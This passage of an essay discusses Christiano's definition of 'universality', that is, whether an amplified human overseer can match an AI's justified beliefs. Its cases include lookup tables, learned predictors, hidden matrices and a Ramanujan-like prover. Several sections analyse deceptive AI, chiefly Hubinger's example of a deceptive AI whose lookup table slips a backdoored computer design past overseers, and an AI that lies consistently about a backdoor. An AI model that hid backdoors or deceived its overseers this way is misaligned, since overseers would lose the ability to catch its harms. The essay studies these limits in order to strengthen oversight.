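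Both the weaker condition and the strong one face a further difficulty. Elga doubts that anyone deserves complete deference, because if his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Similarly, an assessor who thinks there is any chance that A is faulty should conclude that it is if it gives a sufficiently bizarre answer. Neither the inequality nor the equation then holds exactly, so a usable definition would need to tolerate rare failures.

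### Whether trust is enough

An assessor can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Christiano thinks it is unachievable for A to always be better informed in fact, and he defends the subjective condition by what it is for. He says people worry about AI because they have an argument that something bad will happen, so a technique that removes their reasons for expecting it has dealt with the problem that motivated them. He accepts that bad things may still happen, and he would keep looking for other reasons to expect them.

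One possible objection is that this makes persuasiveness the standard. If A searches for the most persuasive argument for each answer, it may find one that is wrong, and the assessor will trust it anyway. For example, A might have a compelling argument that a bridge design is safe and give it a 0.99 probability of being safe, while C has simulated the bridge in high winds and gives it 0.2.

The assessor's trust must survive any finite information about what both sides believe, which answers this worry. If the assessor has reason to believe C's simulation, hearing 0.2 will lower their confidence in the bridge, so A doesn't dominate. The assessor might also hear C's opinion of each step in A's argument, so a misleading argument can't pass if C detects that it's misleading and the assessor has reason to believe C.

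The resulting guarantee is that the assessor expects C to have no advantage over A. Christiano considers this much stronger than a fixed probability of failure, because a system that fails on a known 1% of designs gives an adversary a reason to look for those designs.

But the information concerns only what A and C believe, so a flaw in the bridge that neither has noticed can go undetected. How much each piece of information counts also depends on the assessor's standards. Someone who trusts an astrological almanac above any meteorologist will judge that the almanac dominates the best weather model, and no list of the model's forecasts will change their mind. Requiring trust to survive every finite report protects against facts the assessor hasn't heard, but it can't correct an assessor who weighs facts badly.

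Christiano regards the dependence on an assessor as an artefact of his approach. He hopes that a better definition will not need an assessor, probably because it will specify directly what makes a belief justified. Specifying this might also be necessary to prove that any system is universal. Philosophers have worked extensively on very similar problems without making the kind of progress he needs.

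## An always-yes program and a lookup table, and what counts as a belief

Suppose a program prints "yes" to every question. Someone asks it whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, that is, whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The program prints "yes", which is correct, although mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem. It would also print "yes" if asked whether the theorem is false.

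Nobody would say that this program knows the theorem. But C can be any program, and A has to dominate the beliefs that every reasonable procedure would ascribe to C, so it matters which procedures are reasonable. One procedure takes the program's answers at face value and ascribes to it a belief in everything. This causes no trouble, because the assessor knows in advance what the program will print. Hearing the answer teaches the assessor nothing, so any A they already trust will dominate the program.

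Another procedure ascribes to the program every true statement and no false ones. The program would print "yes" to each of those statements, so the ascription partly fits its output. The assessor should trust these beliefs completely, and A would have to know every truth the language can express to dominate them. No tree of people could then dominate even this one-line program. Christiano's rule that the ascription mustn't do the "hard work" excludes this procedure, because the procedure itself has to work out which statements are true.

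The rule still allows arbitrary fixed beliefs, like the adding machine's opinions about God. This doesn't bring back the problem, even though one possible list contains only truths, because a bare list gives no reason to believe its statements. The true list is like the one program in 1,024 that predicts ten coin tosses correctly. The procedure that ascribes "whatever is true" is different because its description guarantees that the list is right.

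### How much work an interpreter may do

Many cases are less clear. Suppose a program that plays random legal chess moves happens to make a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate nine moves later. An interpreter who assumes the program wants to win might conclude that it foresaw the checkmate, though only the interpreter did. The same inference would be fair for a strong chess engine.

Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests a way to tell such cases apart. Some philosophers argue that a waterfall can be said to compute anything, including good chess moves, if one suitably labels its initial and final states. Aaronson replies that using the waterfall to choose a move would require a procedure for translating the chess position into a state of the water and the resulting state back into a move. He conjectures that any such procedure that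 played well could play equally well without the waterfall, using similar time and memory.

One could therefore test an ascription by removing C and checking whether the interpreter does just as well. An interpreter who credits the always-yes program with all truths does just as well without it, but one who relies on a chess engine's moves loses most of what they knew about the position.

Complexity theorists have a formal version of this precaution. They call a problem P-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They show this by reducing every other polynomial-time problem to it. If the reduction could itself use polynomial time, every problem would qualify, because the reduction could solve the original problem directly and ignore the supposedly hard one. So theorists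 commonly restrict the reduction to a very small memory. By analogy, a reasonable ascription might be one too weak to answer the questions without C.

This doesn't yet define "reasonable". Even the weakest procedure can print the right answer for Fermat's theorem alone, so the restriction only makes sense for a whole family of questions. As Aaronson points out, one question can belong to many families. For example, whether 432,150 is composite is an instance of both a hard problem about large numbers and a trivial one about numbers ending in 0. A strict limit might also exclude too much, since reading people's beliefs off an atom-by-atom simulation of a room takes considerable work, even if the simulation contains all the facts.

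### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on *Towards formalizing universality* that we can't infer an agent's beliefs from its outputs without assuming something about how rational it is. If the agent is imperfectly rational, he argued, someone has to specify the irrationality by hand, so the interpreter is prescribing beliefs rather than ascribing them.

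He was extending a result about preferences from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Let π be an agent's policy, which specifies what it does in each situation. A reward function R says how much the agent values each action, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who knows π wants to find p and R such that

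p(R) = π.

Any reward function R is compatible with an agent's policy π, because one possible planner p ignores R and always outputs π. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. One very simple explanation is that the agent values doing exactly what it does and always takes the action it values most at that moment. And for any plausible pair of p and R, there is another of similar complexity in which the agent has the opposite values and plans to achieve as little of them as possible. The argument about simplicity assumes a "reasonable" programming language for measuring complexity, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so it isn't a full proof.

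The same trick works for beliefs. If a chess player moves his queen to a square where his opponent can take it, he may want to win and think the queen is safe, or want to lose and know that it isn't.

An agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its beliefs, even if we assume the agent is rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that chooses the treatment it expects to work best and correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its present patients. Its behaviour doesn't reveal what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. For them, its model of the world could favour one treatment by as much as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, or the other by as much as 0.4, and still fit everything that anyone has observed.

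Christiano's definition covers every reasonable interpretation, so A must dominate the chess player's beliefs under both accounts of what he wants.

This is a good reply because contradictory ascriptions often carry the same information. Suppose a strong engine's moves imply that White is winning if the engine wants to win, and that Black is winning if it wants to lose. An assessor who knows that programmers built the engine to win can use the first ascription as it stands or reverse the second, and learn who is ahead either way. A must know who is ahead in both cases. The twin with opposite values would be disastrous for a robot that had to serve one set of preferences, but it adds nothing to A's task.

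The objection still applies to the word "reasonable". Christiano's working definition is a handful of examples, so someone has to judge which other procedures resemble them. If the judge admits too many, they will include the procedure that ascribes all truths, and no A will qualify. Admitting too few is more dangerous because it gives false assurance. A may count as universal while an AI holds knowledge that none of the admitted procedures would find. Christiano therefore has good reason to be generous. The exact boundary also matters less when interpretation takes little time. If it takes an hour to work out what C's output implies and A has a thousand hours, A can work it out too.

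### Tests for whether an AI has a belief

Philosophers don't agree on a theory of belief, and technical work often stipulates one. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model. Some recent work offers criteria that could make "reasonable" more precise.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave language models sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, which player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments had turned out. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used z to predict the rest of the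 answers.

A single real number can encode any behaviour if the interpreter is free to decode it in any way, since its digits could simply list the answers. So they required the chance of acting to rise with z, according to

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They remained accurate for the most capable models in settings, and for ways of framing a decision, that hadn't been used to fit the formula. Weaker models did much worse. An always-yes program would give z nothing to explain.

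The restriction on decoding serves the same purpose as Aaronson's restriction on reductions, which makes it a promising part of a definition. But the test depends only on outputs, so an AI that lied consistently about a backdoor, and acted in keeping with the lie, would pass the test for a belief it didn't hold.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a causal test for beliefs inside a model. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. However, it might have recovered the list of moves from that activity and learned the rules of Othello itself, in which case the probe, rather than the model, would have worked out the state of the board. So the researchers edited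 the activity to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the model itself kept track of the board.

Other philosophical criteria are stricter than universality requires. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coheres with other such states, works uniformly across subjects and guides behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that a state could meet these criteria and still be mere acceptance, like a lawyer's working assumption that her client is innocent. They would distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the practical stakes and observing what the system does.

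An overseer needn't settle that question. If C's working assumption is accurate because of work C has done, A needs to know it too, whether or not philosophers would call it a belief. Requiring uniformity could be harmful, because a plagiarist AI may recognise one book by a method it uses nowhere else, and its overseer lacks exactly that knowledge.

### A deceptive system replaced by a table

Hubinger raised a case in *Nuances with ascription universality* where examining a program's inner workings would find nothing, however good the method. A lookup table replaces an AI that is deceiving its programmers. The table lists what the AI would output for every possible input, so it gives the same deceptive answers. But it does no planning, so there is no hidden reasoning to which anyone could ascribe beliefs.

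Nobody will build a complete table, since one covering every message of a hundred letters and spaces would need about 10¹⁴³ entries. But Hubinger thinks training could produce something similar through distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs of a more powerful system. Iterated amplification does this whenever a model learns the answers of a person working with several copies of that model.

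Suppose one entry in the table is a design for a computer with a backdoor. An assessor who considers the table only as a list of entries has no reason to think that the design contains a working backdoor. So A can dominate the table without knowing about the backdoor, and an overseer who relies on A may approve the design. The rule that lets A ignore the always-yes program's correct answer about Fermat also lets it ignore the table. Nobody did any work to make the always-yes program right, whereas the AI that filled the table did a great deal of work before its programmers replaced it.

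Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate, but replied that A should have to dominate the process that produced it. If C includes the deceptive AI as well as the table, A must know what that AI knew, including that the backdoor works. This answers the objection in principle. Christiano handles a lucky program the same way, by including in C the selection process that found it.

In practice, dominating the whole process, including training, could take a lot of computation. Suppose training a model takes ten billion times as much computation as producing one answer. With a blow-up factor of 5, dominating the whole process would take 50 billion times the computation behind the answer, whereas dominating only that computation would take five times. Some of that work could serve many questions.

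The overseer would also need access to the process. Hubinger warns that making every part of a finished AI transparent might not be enough if its training can't be made equally transparent. Its developers would have to keep records of training, and perhaps earlier versions of the model. If they trained it on text written by another company's AI, that other AI is also part of the process, and they may have no access to it.

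### Universality without the word "belief"

Maggie Hayes (2021), in *Universality and the "Filter"*, tried to remove the problem by rewriting the definition. She counted 60 uses of "belief" in Christiano's post and argued that they don't all mean the same thing, and that the word should be kept for something closer to human belief. She replaced it with κ, a list of "action-shaping intelligible information". Each item in κ must be a fact that someone could state in a sentence, such as "the sky is blue", and must help cause what the computation does.

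The causal condition excludes Fermat's theorem from the always-yes program's κ, because no fact about the theorem affects what the program prints. Hayes recognises that without this condition, one could add any number of irrelevant facts to the list. But she doesn't supply the theory of causation that the condition needs.

Researchers can test causation in the Othello model by editing its internal activity. This doesn't resolve Christiano's difficulty with the program that returns 1 for 113327, because nobody can make the number composite and run the program again.

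The new wording also does not settle what to do about the lookup table. The fact that the backdoor works affected the AI that filled in the table, but it has no further effect when someone looks up an entry. Whether that fact belongs in the table's κ depends on how far back one traces the causes. Christiano's definition raises the same question when one decides how much of the training process to include in C.

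## Learned predictors that deduce, simulate or use unfamiliar methods

A computation's beliefs are hardest to match when they come from a method with a good record, so most of Christiano's hard cases concern a computation C that works in two stages. First, C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a large set of past questions whose answers people know. Then it runs f on new questions. Training a neural network and then using it is one example.

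An assessor who knows that C chose f for its track record has reason to trust f's answers, and perhaps also its intermediate conclusions. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of a program that labels photographs. A simple program may detect a curve that typically appears in pictures of dogs, while a sophisticated one may draw complex conclusions about the whole scene. A can't ignore these conclusions just because nobody has explained how the program reaches them.

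The search can also be hidden inside a larger computation. For example, in a large group of people, habits that work may spread while others die out, so the group may end up with sound practices that no member can justify. Christiano wants universality to cover such cases too, which is one reason he defines it for arbitrary computations.

### Deduction from axioms

Suppose f answers questions about a poker player called Bob. It starts from the facts of the hand and some axioms, such as the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". It makes a short series of deductions and gives an answer consistent with them. The natural ascription is that C believes every statement f deduces.

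A tree that can see the past questions can acquire the same beliefs as f. It follows f's deductions on those questions, works out how probable the known answers would be if the axioms were true, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the axioms are true. If that probability is high, the tree follows f's deductions on the new question and reaches the same conclusions.

For example, suppose the axiom implies that Bob bluffs 80% of the time when his eyes twitch and 20% of the time when they don't. The rival hypothesis is that he bluffs half the time either way. The tree starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 in favor of the axiom. In the record, Bob showed his cards after 60 hands, and the rule "he's bluffing exactly when his eyes twitch" was right about 48 of them.

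Each of those 48 hands was 1.6 times as likely under the axiom as under its rival (0.8/0.5), and each of the other 12 was 0.4 times as likely (0.2/0.5). The record multiplies the odds by 1.6⁴⁸ × 0.4¹², or about 105,000, which brings them to 105 to 1 in favour of the axiom, a probability of 99%. After only 20 hands with the same success rate, the probability would have been below 5%.

Bob's eyes now twitch as he makes a large bet. The tree concludes that he is probably bluffing, and so probably doesn't hold the ace that his bet was meant to suggest. If f deduced this about the ace while computing its answer, the tree now believes it too.

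The starting odds have to reflect how widely C searched. Among a million worthless rules, one or two would be right on at least 48 of the 60 hands by luck. If the tree had no more reason to expect the twitching rule to work than any of a million others, it should give that rule starting odds of about 1 to a million. After the same record, the rule would be only about 10% probable.

The argument for this case is nearly complete. The tree has to work through f's deductions on all the past questions, but C also had to run f on those questions to select it. If an axiom never affected a past answer, the record doesn't support it, and the assessor has no more reason to trust it than the tree does. The argument mainly assumes that people understand f's axioms. As Christiano notes, f could also use unfamiliar concepts in its deductions, and the tree would then have to find out what they meant.

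### Simulating a room atom by atom

Suppose instead that f models a physical situation, calculates how it will develop and takes its answer from the result. The tree can test f's physics the same way it tested the twitching rule, by calculating what that physics implies for the past questions.

In this example, f simulates the position and velocity of every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. Even if f reports only the temperature at noon, its simulation also determines whether Alice heard Bob's last remark and is about to walk out. Christiano assumes that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to C, although he acknowledges that "reasonable" is vague.

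The tree could trust the physics and have the whole list of atoms without knowing any of this, because nothing in the list is labelled "Alice". It also needs a bridging hypothesis, a guess about how a computation's internal quantities correspond to facts people can state. One such hypothesis is that the atoms in a certain region make up Alice, and that she is speaking when the ones in her throat move in a certain way.

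The tree can test such a hypothesis against what people already know about Alice. If they know thirty independent yes-or-no facts about what she did on earlier occasions, a hypothesis no better than guessing has about a one in a billion chance of matching them all. The tree can also check whether the resulting story makes sense, for example whether it puts Alice in two places at once or has her reply to a remark she didn't hear.

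The tree has to find a hypothesis before it can test one, and Christiano hopes that finding one isn't much harder than C's original search for the physics. C selected f because it explained many high-level facts, so f must already contain part of the correspondence. To explain those facts, f had to turn a description such as "two people in a closed room with the heating on" into an arrangement of atoms, and then turn the final arrangement into an answer.

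How much this helps depends on how much of the correspondence is missing. Suppose that finding an n-bit program by brute force takes about 2ⁿ tries, and that f is 40 bits long, which is unrealistically short. If the rest of the bridging hypothesis is 30 bits long, finding it adds about 0.1% to the number of tries. If it is 60 bits long, finding it takes about a million times as many tries as finding f.

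Christiano's reason for hope applies only to the parts of the correspondence that f needed. If all the past questions were about temperature, f had to encode what a thermometer is but not what it looks like when Alice is angry. The people in the tree would have to supply the latter from their own knowledge.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later found a similar problem in a much simpler world. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The game takes perhaps 200 bits to specify, but explaining a regularity on the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, and there is no limit to how much longer than the rules an explanation can be.

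ARC responds by counting the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. For example, gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a noticeable regularity only if the grid is large enough for them to form often by chance. Someone who searched random patterns with as much computation as the simulation uses would therefore discover gliders about as quickly as they appeared.

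By this reasoning, the search for a bridging hypothesis could use as much computation as simulating the whole room, far more than it takes to write down the laws of physics. The argument about gliders doesn't carry over directly to Alice, because she didn't form by chance in the simulation. But f must have built her from some description, and the tree can start from that description.

### A matrix that nobody has explained

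Many other kinds of reasoning may work well in practice even though people would find them alien. Christiano's example is a program that always answers the same kind of question, such as how likely the stock market is to rise today. The program finds the matrix, a square table of numbers, that has the largest log determinant among those meeting certain constraints. The log determinant is the logarithm of a single number calculated from all the entries. The program then reports the entry in one corner.

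The numbers have an intended meaning that isn't stated in f. Each row stands for an uncertain property of the world, and the entry in row i and column j is the probability that properties i and j both hold, so the entry in row i and column i is the probability that property i holds. This meaning explains the constraints. If i and j together imply k, for instance, the entry for i and j can't be larger than the entry for i and k. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means that the expected square of any weighted sum of the properties can't be negative.

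A smaller version with correlations shows what f does. Suppose rainfall has a correlation of 0.8 with the level of a river, and the level of the river has a correlation of 0.5 with flood insurance claims. Nobody has measured the correlation r between rainfall and claims. With the rows in that order, the matrix is

1  0.8  r
0.8  1  0.5
r  0.5  1

and its determinant is 0.11 + 0.8r − r². The determinant can't be negative, so r must lie between about −0.12 and 0.92. The determinant is largest, at 0.27, when r is 0.4, and so is its logarithm. So f "believes" that the correlation is 0.4, although anything in that range is consistent with the constraints.

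One argument for this choice is that if the three quantities follow a normal distribution, the largest determinant gives the greatest entropy, so f assumes as little as possible beyond the constraints. The value 0.4 is also the correlation one would expect if rainfall were related to claims only through the river (0.8 × 0.5). But the true value could be 0.7, perhaps because heavy rain also damages roofs.

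Christiano doesn't think a universal tree could rely on an argument like this. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding f and might be much harder, and a version people can understand might be much longer than f. He also doubts that every good method has such an argument. He chose a method that does have one because it's easy to imagine a judge who doesn't know the argument. That judge is in the same position as anyone facing a method that has no argument.

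The tree must therefore use f's record to learn to trust the matrix. It can easily learn that the numbers f reports are good forecasts. But a realistic matrix would have many other entries that f never reports, perhaps including the correlation between rainfall and claims. The tree has to work out what the rows mean, and then decide whether success at forecasting one thing is a reason to believe an entry that nobody has tested.

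Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between believing an oracle for extrinsic reasons, such as its track record, and believing a model because of the content of an explanation inside it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a similar issue about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict human behaviour. It criticises the claim that fine-tuning also brought Centaur's internal representations closer to human brain activity, and asks whether they match better only because Centaur predicts behaviour better.

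Christiano suggests how a Bayesian might nevertheless come to trust the rest of the matrix. The statement "f makes good predictions" explains the record, but it includes all of f, with its long list of constraints. That makes it complicated and so gives it a low prior probability, which is a reason for the Bayesian to look for a simpler explanation. Once they guess that one row stands for rainfall and another for the river's level, many constraints follow from familiar facts and no longer need to be listed.

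This leaves two hypotheses. The cautious one is that maximising the log determinant, with constraints based on this reading of the rows, happens to give good forecasts. The bold one is that matrices with high log determinants tend to describe the world. Christiano hopes the bold hypothesis is simpler, because it explains both why f's constraints match what we know and why its forecasts succeed, whereas under the cautious one these are separate facts.

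Under the bold hypothesis, r is probably close to 0.4, but the cautious one gives the tree no special reason to prefer that value. If the tree spread its belief evenly over the permitted range, it would give only a 19% chance that r is between 0.3 and 0.5. An assessor who accepted the bold hypothesis would then trust C's matrix over the tree's answer, and the tree would fail to dominate C.

The record can't settle this, because both hypotheses fit it equally well. Suppose each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its prior probability. Then a ten-bit difference in length between the bold and cautious hypotheses makes the shorter one 1,024 times as probable. A different language for stating the hypotheses could easily change which one is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity has the same problem.

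So this part of the case depends on a hope about priors. Christiano hopes, and thinks it plausible, that the simpler explanation will favour the matrix exactly when we would trust it after reflection, and that the tree will be unsure when we would be unsure. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that would apply here. A different kind of danger is that f might be predicting well in order to exploit people's trust later, in which case its record would be just as good.

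### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

People often trust a method before it has much of a track record. If a programmer writes a program that searches for proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker, they expect its theorems to be true without testing hundreds of them. Similarly, an AI might start with strategies that worked in training and later arrive at new ones by reasoning, with little or no testing.

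In Christiano's fourth case, f designs a new reasoner, g. Suppose f forecasts floods and has tested g on only three rivers, and g correctly predicted whether each would flood. Those three predictions multiply the odds that g is better than a coin toss by at most eight. If the tree started with odds of 1 to 1,000, it would still rate g as very unlikely to be any good.

In Christiano's argument, the assessor instead trusts g because they trust f, and f trusts g. A tree that dominates f must also have f's justified beliefs about g, so it expects g to work and understands why. It can then use everything f knows, along with what it already knew, to try to dominate g. This is the original problem with a slightly better starting point, so a general method for solving that problem should work here too. If f had no good reason to trust g, f's beliefs would give the assessor no reason to trust g, and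 the tree would have less to match.

The tree can know that g works without knowing what g concludes, so it has to follow g's work. If f designed g deliberately, f probably knows what g's internal quantities represent, and the tree can get a bridging hypothesis from f instead of searching for one. If f found g by trial and error, it may have no such knowledge, and the tree must again infer what it can from g's record.

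The argument works only if the tree already dominates f, so it can't replace a solution to the earlier cases. The amount of work must also stay manageable when g designs another reasoner, and so on. If dominating each reasoner takes five times the work that reasoner does, dominating the whole series takes five times the work of the whole series. But if each new generation multiplies the work by five again, it grows nearly ten-million-fold after ten generations. Small failures could also accumulate: with an independent 1% chance of failure in each generation, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred generations is 63%.

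Christiano recognised that a tight argument would have to combine this reasoning with the statistical kind. He was still tentatively optimistic about agents that design new agents, but much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

### Whether every method that works has an explanation

In all these cases, the tree needs an account of why the method works, and the account must be short enough to find and use. For the poker program, the account is the axioms, and for the simulated room, it is the physics and a bridging hypothesis. For the matrix, Christiano needs some reading of the rows that makes f's success less surprising and isn't hopelessly long, though he doesn't require an argument from first principles. He gives reasons to hope that such an account will exist, but doesn't prove that one always does.

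ARC has since tried to state a related assumption precisely in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why.

ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit with 30 bits of input and 30 bits of output has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand would. The chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If none do in a particular circuit, ARC expects the circuit's structure to explain why. A circuit that flips every bit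 is an easy example, because it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

The conjecture is that some procedure can check such explanations in time polynomial in the circuit's size. The procedure must accept at least one polynomial-length explanation for every circuit with the property, and reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. If ARC required 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC has found that some researchers share the intuition behind the conjecture and others don't.

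Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argue that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a circuit. If it's false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

They propose testing the idea on neural networks with random weights. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs if its activation function (the operation each unit applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Otherwise, the outputs remain correlated however deep the network is. The coincidence to explain would then be that no input in a certain set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This brings the conjecture closer to real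 AI systems, although the networks are untrained.

Even if an explanation of a network exists, an algorithm still has to find it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an algorithm could build up an explanation as it observes the network's training, in time proportional to the training. The explanation is good enough if another algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, in about the same time. Finding explanations this quickly would fit universality's requirement that the blow-up factor not grow with C.

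In 2025, ARC developed an algorithm that it believes passes this test for random networks, and made substantial progress on wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026, it opened a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. A realistic f would be a much larger network with every layer trained. In the earlier essay that used the Game of Life, ARC said it did not have a strong argument that finding explanations is feasible in the worst case, or a compelling counterexample.

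People may also be unable to use an explanation once they have it. ARC intends its explanations for algorithms, so it expects them to be as large as the network in some cases, and perhaps just as incomprehensible. A tree has to answer questions in English. If its members divided up an explanation containing a trillion numbers, they might each process their part without learning what the whole explanation shows, just as the clerks could run the plagiarist's program without learning that it had copied anything.

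Ayonrinde and Jaburi state an assumption that would fill this gap. They call a concept alien if a model uses it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. Their strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has explanatory knowledge "within some explanatory complexity class". They allow people plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. But they don't define the complexity class or argue that the principle is true. Their weaker version, that people can understand most of the important behaviour, wouldn't be enough, because an overseer could understand nearly everything an AI did and still not notice that it had copied a book.

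The definition of universality might still work even if some methods have no usable explanation. ARC considers a model that predicts the consequences of its actions in detail, but nobody can find an efficient way to use those predictions to tell good actions from bad ones. ARC suggests that, in a deep sense, the model doesn't know the difference either. A reasonable procedure might then not ascribe that knowledge to C, so the tree wouldn't have to match it, though the bad actions would be just as harmful.

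## A theorem prover that reasons like Ramanujan, and the cost of understanding it

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, often without writing proofs, and later mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of them. Alex Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, points out that a universal tree would have to dominate an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepts that people can check such a prover's results by breaking the reasoning into explicit verbal steps, but sees no reason to think such steps could reproduce the intuition behind the results. As far as Zhu knows, no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

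In one story, Ramanujan solves a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to him. Anyone can check that house 204 on a street of 288 works, since the numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

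The flash of insight has a plausible explanation. The puzzle requires 2x² = n(n + 1), which reduces to Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. Someone who had worked on Pell's equation and continued fractions for years might see the connection within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

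The tree might still be unable to match this kind of intuition. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman recalls describing a problem to a famous colleague, who saw in one conversation which assumptions it would need. Friedman and his advisor had taken months to reach the same conclusion. He attributes his colleague's insight to many years of forming mental pictures and trying to find fault with them. A copy of a person with one day to answer a question can use the intuition that person already has, but can't spend years developing new intuition.

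### What reverse engineering might cost

In the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Wei Dai guessed that the tree would have to reverse engineer the prover, working out how and why it works and then reproducing the same kind of reasoning. He thought this was plausible, but he didn't see why a small constant multiple of the prover's budget would be enough, as Christiano hopes. The budget needed could easily grow faster than linearly, or even faster than any polynomial, in the prover's budget.

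Dai reasoned that the tree might have to untangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theories to explain them. To understand a prover that reasons like Ramanujan, it might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. It would then have to work out how the prover uses an approximation of that theory to guide its search.

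Suppose a prover starts equivalent to a tree with a budget of 1,000 hours, and dominating it takes 5,000 hours, so k is 5. Each round of amplification multiplies the equivalent tree's budget by ten. The table shows how k changes if the hours needed to dominate the prover grow in proportion to that budget, and if they grow with the square of the budget.

| Rounds of amplification | Prover's budget (hours) | k if cost is linear | k if cost is quadratic |
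|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 10,000,000 | 5 | 50,000 |

If the overseer is a person consulting copies of the prover, k is roughly the number of copies she needs for each judgment. After four rounds she needs five copies if the time needed to understand the prover grows linearly with the prover's budget, and 50,000 if it grows quadratically. Slightly faster than linear growth would be manageable. If the time grew as the budget to the power 1.1, k would reach only about 13. But if it doubled with every extra 1,000 hours in the budget, k would be 256 after one round, and the overseer would need more than 10³³ hours after two.

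Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, describes one way that understanding could come to require so much work. In the 1980s he studied what it means to understand a program, and built a system that looked for familiar patterns in a program's code and replaced each one with a reference to a library. The rewritten program was meant to be shorter and easier to follow. But a pattern may become visible only after several changes to the code that preserve its behaviour, so recognising it can require a search. If ten changes are possible at each step, there are 100 million sequences of eight steps, and any of them could be the one that reveals the pattern.

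The idealised tree has perfect search, so it could find the right sequence immediately. It could find a theory of logical uncertainty the same way, as long as the theory was short enough for people to read and check. Dai's objection is therefore most serious for the practical version, which has to spend computation on the search.

### Using an intuition because it works

Christiano replied to Dai that a universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works", without knowing why. The reasoner has to do more only if the intuition also reflects facts that can't be tested against the track record that justified trusting it.

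For example, suppose the prover predicts whether each conjecture is true before it looks for a proof. Mathematicians later settle 1,000 of these conjectures, and 980 of the predictions turn out to be right. The tree can then rely on the prover's predictions about similar conjectures with about 98% confidence, using little more computation than it takes to run the prover. But suppose the prover predicts that one conjecture is true because it has detected a hidden structure shared by two branches of mathematics. That structure may imply many other things that nobody can check yet, and the tree has to know those too.

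Similarly, researchers discovered as late as 2011 and 2012 that passing comments in Ramanujan's writings about "simple properties" and "similar outputs" were subtle results in number theory. Someone could have checked every identity he wrote down without suspecting this.

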